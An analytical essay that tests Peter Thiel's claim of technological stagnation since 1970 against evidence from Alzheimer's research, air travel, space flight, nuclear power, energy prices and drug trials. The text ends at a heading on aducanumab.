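# Peter Thiel's stagnation thesis: Alzheimer's disease, CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and the choice of examples

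## What Thiel claims about progress since 1970

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was an early investor in Facebook. Since 2011 he has argued for what is called the stagnation thesis, that technological progress outside computing has been much slower since about 1970 than in the two centuries before. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon hold related views, but Thiel goes further than they do, because he thinks a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has. He counts medicine among the slow fields and often cites Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, as an example.

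Critics say Thiel is wrong about Alzheimer's, his own example. In Engadget's *Peter Thiel is utterly wrong about Alzheimer's*, from June 2025, the Alzheimer's researcher Sterling Johnson pointed out that no treatment existed 40 or 50 years ago. Critics also say Thiel ignores CRISPR, a method of cutting or changing DNA at a chosen place, and mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a viral protein that trains the immune system.

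Whether either reply works depends on which claim it is a reply to, and Thiel has made more than one.

### The essay and the two interviews

Thiel set out the thesis in "The End of the Future", an essay published in the conservative magazine National Review on 3 October 2011. Ngo and Nixon's later compilation of his statements on progress reproduces much of it. The essay discusses travel, energy and farming before it turns to medicine. Innovation in medicine and biotechnology "has not stalled completely", Thiel writes, though he sees signs of slower progress and lower expectations. Congress promised in 1970 to beat cancer within six years, but 41 years later cancer had not been beaten. Male life expectancy in the United States kept rising, but by his figures the gain slowed from 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 to 3.8 years over the next two decades. Drug companies had few big-selling drugs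 in development and were closing research departments.

Thiel mentions Alzheimer's once in that passage, to make a political point. He thought politicians would now find it much harder to persuade a more sceptical public to start a war on Alzheimer's like the war on cancer, even though nearly a third of 85-year-old Americans had some form of dementia. He did not claim that research on the disease had made no progress.

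In June 2025 Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that "we've made zero progress in 40 to 50 years" on dementia and Alzheimer's, Engadget reported. He said researchers were stuck on beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in plaques in patients' brains, and called the field a "stupid racket" whose members reinforced one another. But he also told Douthat that stagnation was "never an absolute thesis". He said that progress had slowed and that he had always made an exception for computing.

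The third text, an interview with the student magazine The Harvard Salient (2026), discusses the causes of the slowdown and possible remedies more fully than the other two. Thiel is again careful about the facts of the slowdown. He says measuring progress is "extremely difficult, but that is no excuse for nihilism". On health, he claims only that life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century, and he does not mention Alzheimer's.

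### Bits, atoms and two yardsticks

Thiel contrasts "bits", meaning computing (chips, software and the internet), with "atoms", meaning the physical world, including medicine, and treats bits as the exception to the slowdown. In a talk at the Wharton business school, which Ngo and Nixon excerpt, he spoke of enormous innovation in bits over 40 or 50 years and "somewhat less" in atoms, and he named clean technology, energy, transportation and biomedicine as the slow fields. He thinks the meaning of "technology" has narrowed with the slowdown. He told The Harvard Salient that in 1967 the word meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, whereas now it usually means computers alone.

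Thiel exempts computing from his stagnation thesis, but computing and physical technology overlap. In a 2015 conversation with Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he said the natural hope was for information technology to broaden out and start to affect the world of atoms. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects that digital tools now shape physical industries, including drug discovery, so a thesis that excludes computing also excludes some physical progress. This seems right to me as a warning about classification, because anyone who credits a computer-designed drug to computing can make medicine look stagnant by definition. The sensible rule is to classify a technology by what it does for people. Under that rule, a treatment is medicine however many computers helped to make it,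 so Thiel can't use the exception for computing to set aside CRISPR or mRNA vaccines.

Thiel is also loose about what he compares the present with. Sometimes it is the speed of earlier progress, and sometimes it is what people used to expect. The 2011 essay opens its case with the "admittedly lofty hopes of the 1950s and 1960s". It cites a 1967 bestseller in which the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber wrongly predicted that Americans would soon work only 147 days a year. But a failed forecast is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the forecast may have been unrealistic from the start. Thiel partly concedes this elsewhere, when he allows that jet packs may just be a bad idea. The broken promise on cancer has the same defect, because six years was never a reasonable deadline. Because the thesis is a claim about speed, only a comparison with earlier speed can test it.

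### A careful version and a strong one

The careful version of the thesis is that progress outside computing has been slower on average since about 1970 than it was before. The strong version is that nothing much has happened since then, either in a particular field or anywhere.

Over the years, Thiel has alternated between saying that there has been no progress and saying that progress has slowed. Debating Eric Schmidt of Google in 2012, he said there had been basically no progress on energy. In 2016 he told the journalist Bill Kristol that biotechnology had seen some progress but seemed to have decelerated. Ngo and Nixon's collection includes both remarks. In *Back to the Future*, a book review for First Things, he wrote that the world looked much as it had in 1969, "just with faster computers and uglier cars". In his later interview with Douthat, he used both the phrases "never an absolute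 thesis" and "zero progress".

Critics are entitled to take Thiel literally when he says there has been "zero progress" on Alzheimer's. But some of his wording is surely just how people talk, and a generous listener might take him to mean that nobody has been cured.

Critics can't fairly treat Thiel's sentence about Alzheimer's as his whole thesis. If a drug slows the disease even slightly, or if doctors can now detect it years earlier, then the claim that there has been no progress on Alzheimer's is false. The more careful claim that progress has been slow would survive, since a modest advance after half a century is what slow progress would look like. But even if Thiel were entirely right about Alzheimer's, it would not follow that medicine as a whole had slowed, because treatment of many other diseases could still have improved.

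CRISPR and the mRNA vaccines show that medicine made important advances after 1970, which is consistent with the careful version of Thiel's thesis, that progress slowed. To show that the rate of progress did not fall, a critic would have to compare them with the advances of the earlier period, including penicillin and the polio vaccine.

The careful version of Thiel's thesis is hard to refute, which is also a weakness. In another interview, Thiel told Kristol that specific successes "may be symptomatic of general failure". He was talking about Facebook, but the same reasoning can explain away any counterexample. When Cowen asked him in 2015 which number would show that the stagnation was over, Thiel rejected the premise because the future depends on what people choose to do. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Cowen's question of how anyone would know. Thiel was more accommodating in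 2026, when he told The Harvard Salient that people may measure progress however they want, by plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head, provided the thing is measurable. He suspects that people who prefer unmeasurable goods such as happiness secretly agree with him.

Being free to choose the measure of progress makes it easy to cherry-pick, which means choosing examples because they support a conclusion and leaving out comparable ones that do not. If treatment improved for seven diseases out of ten, a speaker who accurately describes only the other three still gives a misleading picture of medicine, and so does an opponent who describes only the best two. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* accuses Thiel of "an overly selective reading of history", but replies to him have had the same fault from the beginning. On the day the National Review essay appeared, the blogger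 Pollack (2011) replied in *Whither Hence?* that he read several science newsletters and saw "briskly accelerating progress in many fields", including biotechnology. This evidence was also selective, because science newsletters do not report the projects that went nowhere.

In 2015 Thiel noticed that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence kept citing self-driving cars, and remarked that their always using the same example "suggests that maybe there's not that much to it". That suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to anyone, including Thiel, who keeps returning to Alzheimer's or CRISPR.

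### Why progress slowed, on his account

Thiel treats the cause of the slowdown as a separate and harder question. In the 2026 interview, his "cop-out answer" is that there are more explanations than are needed to account for it. He sorts them into nature and nurture. The nature explanation is that scientists ran out of easy ideas. He resists it because he finds it self-serving, since people who failed would rather blame the universe. This objection is about motives, so it leaves open whether the explanation is true.

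Thiel prefers the nurture explanation. In his view, the culture turned against risk and science became "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". He traces the bureaucracy to the Second World War, when the government put large sums into a free market of independent scientists and built the atomic bomb in three and a half years. In the long run, he says, this funding led to a monoculture. In the 1950s and 1960s, an official at the Pentagon's research agency could give money to twenty talented people he knew. From the 1970s, by Thiel's account, formal applications and peer review replaced this practice, and eccentric scientists lost out.

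Thiel attributes the aversion to risk to fear of what science can do. After the atomic bomb, he argues, people began to wonder whether technology was a trap humanity had set for itself. He calls this the "dual-use" problem, meaning that the same discovery can serve peaceful and military ends, and he thinks it also led to the regulation of nuclear power. To explain why the slowdown came some 25 years after the bomb, he suggests that childhood reading played a role, since the post-war generation read Dr. Seuss where earlier children had read Tintin and the Hardy Boys. He gives no evidence for this, and it's hard to think what evidence could support it.

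Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, disputes Thiel's cultural explanation, particularly his statement to Douthat that progress stopped around Woodstock because "the hippies did win". Heer replies that Richard Nixon won, and after him Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who cut taxes and regulation without ending the stagnation. That doesn't rule out regulation as a cause in medicine, since neither Reagan nor Thatcher abolished the testing of drugs. Heer accepts that there was a slowdown, which a person can do while rejecting Thiel's explanation for it. The left-wing historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner also described a long downturn from the early 1970s, with slower innovation and growth, but they attributed it to the workings of capitalism.

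Thiel's explanation for slow progress in medicine has narrowed over time. In 2011 he gave three possible reasons for the shortage of important new drugs, each with a "perhaps": the complexity of human biology, the fecklessness of biologists, and the stubbornness of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. In 2026 he says "It's probably the FDA". He reasons that biotechnology companies hold legal monopolies on their drugs and can charge extraordinary prices, so something must be badly wrong if they still have not produced many new treatments. But high prices do not make human biology less complex, so he has dropped that explanation without ruling it out. Blaming the FDA also fits poorly with what he told Douthat about Alzheimer's, where he blamed the researchers.

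His other complaints about the FDA vary in quality. He has said that the agency charges $1.3 billion per new drug. Companies do spend about that much for each drug that succeeds, but most of the money goes to research and trials, including those of drugs that fail, and very little goes to fees. His comparison with the $100,000 or so that he thinks it takes to start a software company is more defensible. *EA as Antichrist* quotes him as saying that the rest of the world defers to the FDA, so an American rule slows medicine everywhere. He also suspects, without offering evidence, that the agency cannot approve many widely used new drugs because paying for them would bankrupt the country.

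### What he would do about it

Thiel's remedies are less developed than his diagnosis. In 2011 he complained that no American political leader of either party would cut health care spending to free up money for biotechnology research. By 2015 he was pessimistic that government would solve the problem, and said he would rather help people succeed at the margins than go to Washington and beg the regulators to be reasonable. As of 2026 he does not know how to fix the universities. He puts his hope in private companies, though he admits that this answer "always feels like propaganda" and that markets are not great at basic research.

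Thiel would drop the requirement for double-blind studies of new drugs because he thinks people should be free to use any drug that is safe. About six years before the 2026 interview, he invested in companies developing psychedelic drugs. He expected them to get around the double-blind requirement, since patients can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. By his account, the FDA realized what the companies were doing and became stricter about safety instead.

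### How drug trials and approval work

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, a dummy version with no active ingredient. With enough patients, the two groups will be about equal in age, severity of illness and everything nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got what. This guards against the effects of hope on how patients feel and how doctors score them. This bias is a considerable risk in dementia trials, where the score comes largely from interviews with patients and their families.

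Thiel has a fair point that blinding fails for some drugs, but a trial can still assign patients at random without blinding them. His proposal to let anyone take the drug would also remove the randomly assigned comparison group. This hardly matters for a drug that rescues people from a deadly infection, since anyone can see that they lived. But Alzheimer's patients decline over years and at very different speeds, so no doctor can tell how fast a particular patient would have declined without treatment. Researchers could compare people who chose the drug with people who did not, but those groups may differ in wealth, health and much else. Thiel's proposal would therefore remove the best way to find out whether he is right about Alzheimer's.

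Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for the first signs that it works. Phase 3 is the main test, usually a randomised trial with hundreds or thousands of patients, or tens of thousands for some vaccines. The company then submits the results to the FDA, whose reviewers weigh benefit against harm.

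Until 1962, American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress began requiring proof that drugs work after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. Letting people use any safe drug would in effect restore the older rule. The FDA already has faster routes to approve drugs. Since 1992 it has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a marker, such as a blood test or a brain scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company generally has to confirm the benefit afterwards. In a declared emergency, the agency can also authorise a product before full approval.

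Approval means that a drug's effect is judged to be worth its risks, but it does not indicate how large the effect is, and the same trial result can look large or small depending on how it is expressed. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 people on placebo fall ill during a trial, compared with 10 out of 1,000 on the drug. The relative reduction is 50 percent. The absolute reduction is one percentage point, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which means that doctors must treat 100 people to prevent one case. Both figures are correct, but companies tend to quote the relative reduction and sceptics the absolute one. Where a trial measures decline on a scale, the relative effect is the percentage by which the drug slowed the decline, and the absolute effect is the difference in points. If patients on placebo decline only slightly during the trial, a difference of a fraction of a point can be a sizeable percentage.

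## Examples from transport, energy and everyday life

Thiel's best-known line about technology comes from the manifesto of Founders Fund, his venture capital firm: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The 140 characters refer to Twitter's original limit on the length of a post. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* collects many similar contrasts from Thiel's early talks and writings, often about planes, rockets, power stations and bridges. Anyone can check such examples, but the conclusion depends heavily on which feature of a plane or power station one measures.

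### Travel speed

Thiel wrote in the 2011 essay that "we are no longer moving faster" (quoted in Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel*, 2011). Sailing ships got faster from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, trains in the nineteenth, and cars and aeroplanes in the twentieth. He argued that this trend reversed when Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient that people travel considerably more slowly than they did in the 1990s if airport security is included.

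The basic facts are right. According to British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde*, the plane cruised at 1,350 miles an hour and flew from London to New York in under three and a half hours, compared with about eight for an ordinary jet. Today's airliners cruise at 550 to 600 miles an hour, so the fastest flight a passenger can buy is slower than it was in 1976.

But Thiel is measuring the fastest speed available to passengers, and hardly anyone travelled at it. British Airways carried about 2.5 million people on Concorde in 27 years, on just under 50,000 flights, an average of about 50 passengers on a plane with 100 seats. The world's airlines now carry 2.5 million people about every five hours. For passengers on other planes, cruising speeds stopped rising around 1960, after jets such as the Boeing 707 replaced propeller planes. This stagnation began before Thiel's own date for the slowdown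 and has lasted longer than the one he describes.

Top speed as a measure also leaves out cost. Air & Space's *Au Revoir, Concorde* (2004) puts the average round-trip fare at $12,000 and fuel use at a ton per seat. MPR News' *20 years ago, the supersonic passenger jet Concorde flew for the last* (2023) reports round-trip fares of up to $10,000 in the 1990s, or about $20,000 in 2023 money. The makers hoped to sell about 350 Concordes, but The Independent notes that the only customers were British Airways and Air France, which ordered seven each.

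Meanwhile, ordinary flying improved in almost every respect except speed. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and nearly 5 billion in 2025. American fares, adjusted for inflation, have roughly halved since the late 1970s, partly because of deregulation in 1978. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This nearly fortyfold gain in safety is technological progress that a chart of top speeds would not show.

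Supersonic travel has not stalled completely either. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in the 1970s because of the sonic boom, a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a thunderclap. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the ban, which it called "outdated and no longer appropriate", with a noise limit (FAA, 2026). *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Weitering, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finish its rules by mid-2027. Also in June 2026, NASA flew its X-59, an experimental plane shaped to soften the boom to a thump, faster than sound for the first time (NASA, 2026).

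The start-up Boom Supersonic is building an airliner called Overture. Its smaller test jet had gone supersonic six times by September 2026, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026) reported that the company first fired the core of its new engine on 21 November. Boom hopes to carry passengers in 2030. Its earlier target was 2029, but the head of United Airlines, a conditional buyer of 15 jets, dismissed that date, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Even if Overture succeeds, it will cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde.

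The regulator's reversal gives some support to Thiel's complaint about regulation, because the ban kept Concorde off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But airlines could fly it across the Atlantic, and according to National Geographic, most Concorde flights were half-empty.

Flying cars raise a similar question about whether the obstacle is timidity or difficulty. In *The Great Stagnation*, on his website Nintil, José Luis Ricón points out that prototypes existed in 1949. A flying car with wings needs a runway, so only people near an airport could use it. One that takes off vertically needs much more thrust, which means more fuel or heavier batteries, and a lot of noise. Rules may also be part of the problem. Ricón adds that even the aircraft start-up Boom is taking as long as the traditional manufacturers, and infers that such work may be harder than it looks from outside.

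### Apollo

Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. In 2015 Thiel told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that government had declined so far that "you could not even do Apollo" today.

That is still true of landing on the Moon, but less true of travelling there. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission and travelled 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them. They neither landed nor entered lunar orbit (OPB, *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown*, 2026). NASA had intended the next mission, Artemis III, to land. It now plans to use that mission to practise docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in mid-2027, and to attempt the landing with Artemis IV in early 2028 (NASA, 2026). Chandra's *Artemis Rewritten* (2026) explains the change as a way to reduce technical and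 operational risks. If Artemis IV lands on schedule, the gap between crewed landings will be more than 55 years.

A crewed landing is a poor measure of technology, though, because it also depends heavily on funding. NASA received over 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966 and receives less than half a percent today. The public of the 1960s was also less enthusiastic about space than Thiel's account suggests. According to an article excerpted in Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, a majority of Americans thought Apollo worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing. The programme was a race against the Soviet Union, and it ended soon after the United States won.

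Counting only astronauts on the Moon also leaves out other achievements in space. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, and robots have driven across Mars and photographed Pluto. One could fairly answer that none of this is as hard as putting people on the Moon with the computers of 1969. Apollo is a good example of a capability that a rich country let lapse, but it is weak evidence of how fast technology in general was moving before or after 1970.

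### Nuclear power

Thiel complains that a nuclear reactor now takes 15 years to build instead of two. Fifteen years is about right for the United States. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and began selling power from the first in 2023. The pair cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. But two years is too short for any full-size nuclear plant. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first large US civilian plant, took a little over three years to build in the 1950s, and most of the plants that utilities began in the late 1960s took five or more.

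Building times lengthened less in some other countries. France built more than fifty reactors between the early 1970s and the 1990s, and China now typically finishes one in five to seven years. This fits Thiel's preference for cultural and political causes, since engineers still knew how to build reactors. But construction time doesn't measure how well a finished plant runs. American reactors generated about three times as much electricity in 2024 as in 1980, because utilities completed plants already under way and learned to run them at over 90 percent of full output instead of under 60.

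Thiel's explanation of why reactor construction stopped is much weaker. He told The Harvard Salient that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are only the official story. In his version, Canada and the United States gave India reactor technology, India exploded a bomb in 1974, and Washington then set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officially for safety. He said its "real mandate is to stop nuclear proliferation", meaning the spread of nuclear weapons.

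Part of this is true. India made the plutonium for its bomb in a research reactor that Canada supplied, with heavy water from the United States. The test changed American policy. In 1978 Congress tightened the rules on nuclear exports, which the commission licenses. President Carter had halted the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel in 1977 because it separates out plutonium, and the halt held back reactors designed to run on plutonium.

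The commission's origin does not fit, however. Congress created it in 1974, not in the late 1970s as Thiel says, by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the awkward job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill in December 1973, five months before India's test. The motive Thiel proposes is also odd, because the United States already had thousands of warheads, and blocking American power stations would have done little to keep bombs from anyone else. His worry that terrorists might attack thousands of small reactors is more sensible, but it concerns domestic security.

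The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified more than half a dozen reactor designs since 1997, so Thiel is also wrong that almost none have won approval in nearly 50 years. They include the design used at Vogtle and a small modular reactor, the type he gives as an example, which was certified in 2023. He would be right to say that Americans have built almost none of these designs.

Thiel himself once gave a more ordinary explanation. In a 2015 newspaper article quoted in Afflictor's *Our Power Grid Could Have Been Carbon-Free Years Ago*, he attributed the cancellation of about a hundred planned reactors to cost overruns, technical challenges, the accident at Three Mile Island and a Hollywood film about a meltdown released the same year. This is closer to the record, although utilities had already cancelled dozens of orders before the accident in March 1979, as demand for electricity grew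 more slowly than they had forecast. The commission then made things worse by demanding expensive changes to half-built plants. The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?*, a review of a book by James Pethokoukis, likewise treats the turn against nuclear power as part of a wider spread of precautionary thinking, without appealing to a hidden purpose.

Reactor construction has resumed on a small scale. In December 2023 the commission allowed Kairos Power to build a molten-salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee. Two years later the commission's staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled power station that TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is building in Wyoming. In 2025 Canada approved construction of a small reactor in Ontario. This is not yet a revival, which would require plants that are finished on time and at a price utilities will pay.

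### Solar panels, batteries, rockets and sequencing

Critics point to physical technologies that have plainly not stagnated. Their usual examples have long price records, which makes them better evidence than a single plane or Moon landing. The prices below are approximate, and those for solar panels and launches are adjusted for inflation.

| Technology | Unit | Earlier price | Recent price |
|---|---|---|---|
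| Solar panels | One watt of capacity | Over $100 (1975) | About $0.10 for Chinese panels (2025) |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | One kilowatt-hour of storage | Over $1,000 (2010) | $108 (2025) |
| Rocket launch | One kilogram to low orbit | Over $50,000 (Space Shuttle) | $3,000 to $4,000 (Falcon 9) |
| DNA sequencing | One human genome | About $100 million (2001) | About $100 (2025) |

These improvements are enormous, and they refute the claim that nothing has happened outside computing. Several also made Thiel's examples out of date. Around 2012 he read Warren Buffett's investment in a railway as a bet that the world would go back to coal and that clean technology would fail. In the 2015 article he objected that wind and solar supplied less than 2 percent of the world's energy and were growing far too slowly to replace fossil fuels. By 2024 wind and solar produced about 15 percent of the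 world's electricity. But fossil fuels still supplied around four-fifths of all energy, and world coal use reached a record that year, so his doubts that wind and solar would replace fossil fuels have held up better than his dismissal of clean technology.

Launch prices fit Thiel's thesis for forty years and then contradict it. Thiel said the Space Shuttle cost more, did less and was more dangerous than the Saturn V, the Apollo rocket. He was right about cost and danger. The Saturn V could put a kilogram into orbit for roughly $5,000 in today's money, about a tenth of the Shuttle's price, and NASA lost two Shuttles and 14 astronauts. Launches became cheap again only in the 2010s, with the Falcon 9 from SpaceX, in which Founders Fund was an early investor. The Falcon 9's advertised price was already low before SpaceX began landing and reusing boosters, but it was only modestly lower than the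 Saturn V's half a century earlier.

A component's price can be as misleading an example as Concorde's speed. Solar panels became a thousand times cheaper, but what households buy is electricity. After inflation, the average price American homes paid for a unit of electricity fell by more than four-fifths between 1920 and 1970 and has barely changed since. That price also covers power lines and pollution controls, so it isn't a pure measure of technology. But it allows a direct comparison of the two periods, which the careful version of the thesis requires, and the result favours Thiel.

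### Everyday life and the time traveller

People often argue for stagnation by imagining a time traveller. Someone who went from 1890 to 1970 would find electric light, cars, jets, television and men who had been to the Moon, while someone who went from 1985 to 2025 would recognise nearly everything except the screens. Thiel made a similar point in a debate with the investor Marc Andreessen when he described people playing with their phones on "a subway from the nineteenth century".

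The comparison is unfair because the first traveller crosses 80 years and the second only 40. It would be fairer to replace the first with someone who travels from 1930 to 1970. This traveller would be less astonished than the original one, since about two-thirds of American homes already had electricity in 1930 and cars were common. But jets, television, antibiotics and the Moon landing would probably still make those 40 years look more eventful than the second traveller's.

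Setting aside screens biases the test further, because it removes the fastest-moving technology from the later period while the earlier period keeps electricity. Without electric light, refrigerators, radio and television, the home of 1970 would look much more like the home of 1930. It is reasonable to ask how physical technology alone has done, but the answer describes only part of what changed in people's lives.

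The test also favours changes that a visitor would notice at a glance. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Essay backup*, recalls that his first car, in 1975, was a Ford Pinto, and says that cars, food and foreign travel have improved greatly since then. Road deaths provide a partial check on his claim about cars. The United States had about 15 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1930, just under 5 in 1970 and about 1.2 in 2024. The rate fell by nearly 3 percent a year before 1970 and by about 2.5 percent a year afterwards, a slight slowdown at most. Better cars, better roads and seat-belt laws all contributed in both periods.

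The slowdown in grain yields that Thiel called "the fading of the true Green Revolution" looks much less dramatic in absolute terms than in percentages, though both measures are valid. By the figures in his 2011 essay, yields rose by 126 percent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 percent in the three decades or so after that. A field that produced 100 sacks in 1950 would therefore have produced 226 in 1980 and about 332 by 2011, so the gain fell only from 126 sacks to 106.

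### Ricón's survey of technologies

One way to avoid relying on a few chosen examples is to look at as many technologies as possible. Ricón tried this in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* (2016). He gathered published records of performance over time, many spanning decades, and looked for a break in the trends around 1970. His charts include computing, coal-fired boilers, energy storage, solar cells, vehicle speeds, the fuel efficiency of aircraft and cars, and experimental fusion reactors.

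Ricón found no general break in the pace of technological improvement. Aircraft speed had stagnated, solar cells and gene editing had improved, and the cost of developing a new drug had risen. A typical technology improved at a fairly steady rate until it neared a limit, and then people switched to another one. He did not deny that economic growth had slowed, but argued that a slowdown in engineering need not be the cause.

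This is much better evidence than either side's favourite cases, but the sample is also biased. Researchers keep long records of technologies that survived and that someone cared to measure, so abandoned projects tend to drop out. One reader, David Milovich, commented that many of the charts track performance but not cost, and that a very efficient car adds little to living standards if hardly anyone can afford it.

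Ricón himself pointed out the largest gap in his evidence, which is that his charts would not show a decline in wholly new technologies even if every existing one kept improving, because the first device of its kind has no history to plot. In his later essay he reports that solar panels and batteries have kept getting better, and he adds one new category, single-cell sequencing, which did not exist until 2009. He leaves open whether fewer new technologies are appearing, because breakthroughs are hard to count and people disagree about which technologies are most important.

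Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as new. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* argues that most breakthroughs recombine older parts, as the aeroplane combined engines, aerodynamics and light materials. Almost nothing or almost everything can count as new, depending on how strict the standard is.

People are also bad at recognising the important technologies of their own time. In 1967, during the period Thiel admires and twenty years after the invention of the transistor, the management writer Peter Drucker complained that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913. Except for plastics, he said, the main sources of growth over those fifty years were industries that were already mature or maturing fast in 1913.

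## Alzheimer's drugs in randomised trials

Thiel's claim of "zero progress in 40 to 50 years" covers a period that began between 1975 and 1985, when doctors had no drug for Alzheimer's disease. Companies have since tested hundreds of compounds. A handful relieve the symptoms slightly, two now on sale slow the decline slightly, and nearly all the others failed. That is a poor record but more than nothing, and much of the argument is about how large an effect must be to count as progress.

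### The amyloid hypothesis

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described two abnormalities in the brain of a woman who had died with dementia: plaques between the nerve cells and tangles inside them. The plaques are mostly amyloid, a fragment that enzymes cut from a larger protein on the surface of nerve cells, and the tangles are made of a different protein, tau.

The amyloid hypothesis is the theory that the build-up of amyloid starts the chain of events that causes Alzheimer's disease. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins published its best-known version in 1992. On this account, amyloid accumulates first, often 15 or 20 years before any symptoms. Tau tangles then spread through the brain, nerve cells die, and memory and judgment fail.

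The best evidence for the theory is genetic. Some families carry mutations in the gene for the larger protein, or in genes for the enzymes that cut it, and members who inherit one usually develop Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the first gene, and they very often develop the disease too. But many old people die with plenty of plaque and no dementia, and tangles correlate with symptoms more closely than plaques do. Perhaps amyloid starts the disease but matters less once it is under way. If so, a drug that removes amyloid from people who already have symptoms might do little for them.

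Most attempts to remove amyloid have used antibodies, the Y-shaped proteins with which the immune system recognises a particular target. A company makes identical copies of one antibody, which patients usually receive through a drip. The Australian neurologist Chris Rowe told Hoffman, in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*, that about 0.1 percent or less of the antibody reaches the brain. There, the antibody's arms attach to amyloid and its stem attracts the brain's immune cells, which swallow and digest the amyloid.

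Doctors can follow the process with brain scans scored in centiloids, where zero is typical of a healthy young adult and 100 of someone with mild Alzheimer's. The scans also reveal the main danger, swelling or bleeding in the brain, which is often harmless but occasionally fatal. This happens because amyloid collects in the walls of blood vessels as well as in plaques, and the vessels can leak when an antibody removes it.

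### Drugs for the symptoms

The first Alzheimer's drugs acted on the chemical messengers between nerve cells, not on amyloid. Tacrine, which the FDA approved in 1993, blocks an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. Nerve cells use this messenger in memory, and Alzheimer's patients have too little of it. Tacrine could damage the liver, and safer drugs of the same type soon replaced it: donepezil in 1996, rivastigmine in 2000 and galantamine in 2001. Memantine, approved in 2003, acts on another messenger, glutamate.

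Randomised trials leave little doubt that these drugs work, but only modestly. After six months, patients on donepezil score nearly three points better than patients on placebo on the ADAS-Cog, a 70-point test of memory and thinking. They then keep declining about as fast as before, from a slightly better position, which is why neurologists call such drugs symptomatic.

The FDA approved no new type of drug for Alzheimer's between 2003 and 2021, so someone who made Thiel's complaint in 2020 would have had 17 years of evidence for it.

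### The antibodies that failed

Companies spent much of that period testing antibodies against amyloid. Santos and da Silva (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, compiled their effects on plaques, and several had almost none. Bapineuzumab went through four large trials. In patients with a gene variant called ApoE4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, it stopped amyloid from increasing but did not reduce it. Solanezumab, which binds to single molecules of amyloid, did not affect the plaques. Crenezumab did not significantly change them either.

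None of these drugs helped patients much, if at all, but their failure is weak evidence about whether removing plaques would help. Researchers have offered other reasons for the failures. Rowe thinks companies used doses that were far too low in the early years, and his colleague Steve Macfarlane told Hoffman that early trials often enrolled people whose disease was too advanced. Some of those trials also admitted patients without checking them for amyloid, so a fair number probably had another kind of dementia.

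Gantenerumab is harder to explain away, but understanding why requires knowing how the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), the scale that most recent trials use, works. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas from 0 to 3: memory, orientation, judgment, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

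In two trials lasting 27 months, gantenerumab lowered amyloid by 66 and 56 centiloids compared with placebo. Lecanemab, which regulators later approved, removed about as much in 18 months. Yet patients on gantenerumab ended up only 0.31 and 0.19 points better on the CDR-SB than those on placebo, differences small enough to be due to chance. Santos and da Silva point out that just over a quarter of the treated patients fell below the level at which a scan counts as positive for amyloid. So perhaps an antibody has to remove nearly all the plaque, or remove it quickly. This is plausible, but researchers proposed this explanation after they knew which drugs had worked.

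### Aducanumab and a regulator that took a risk

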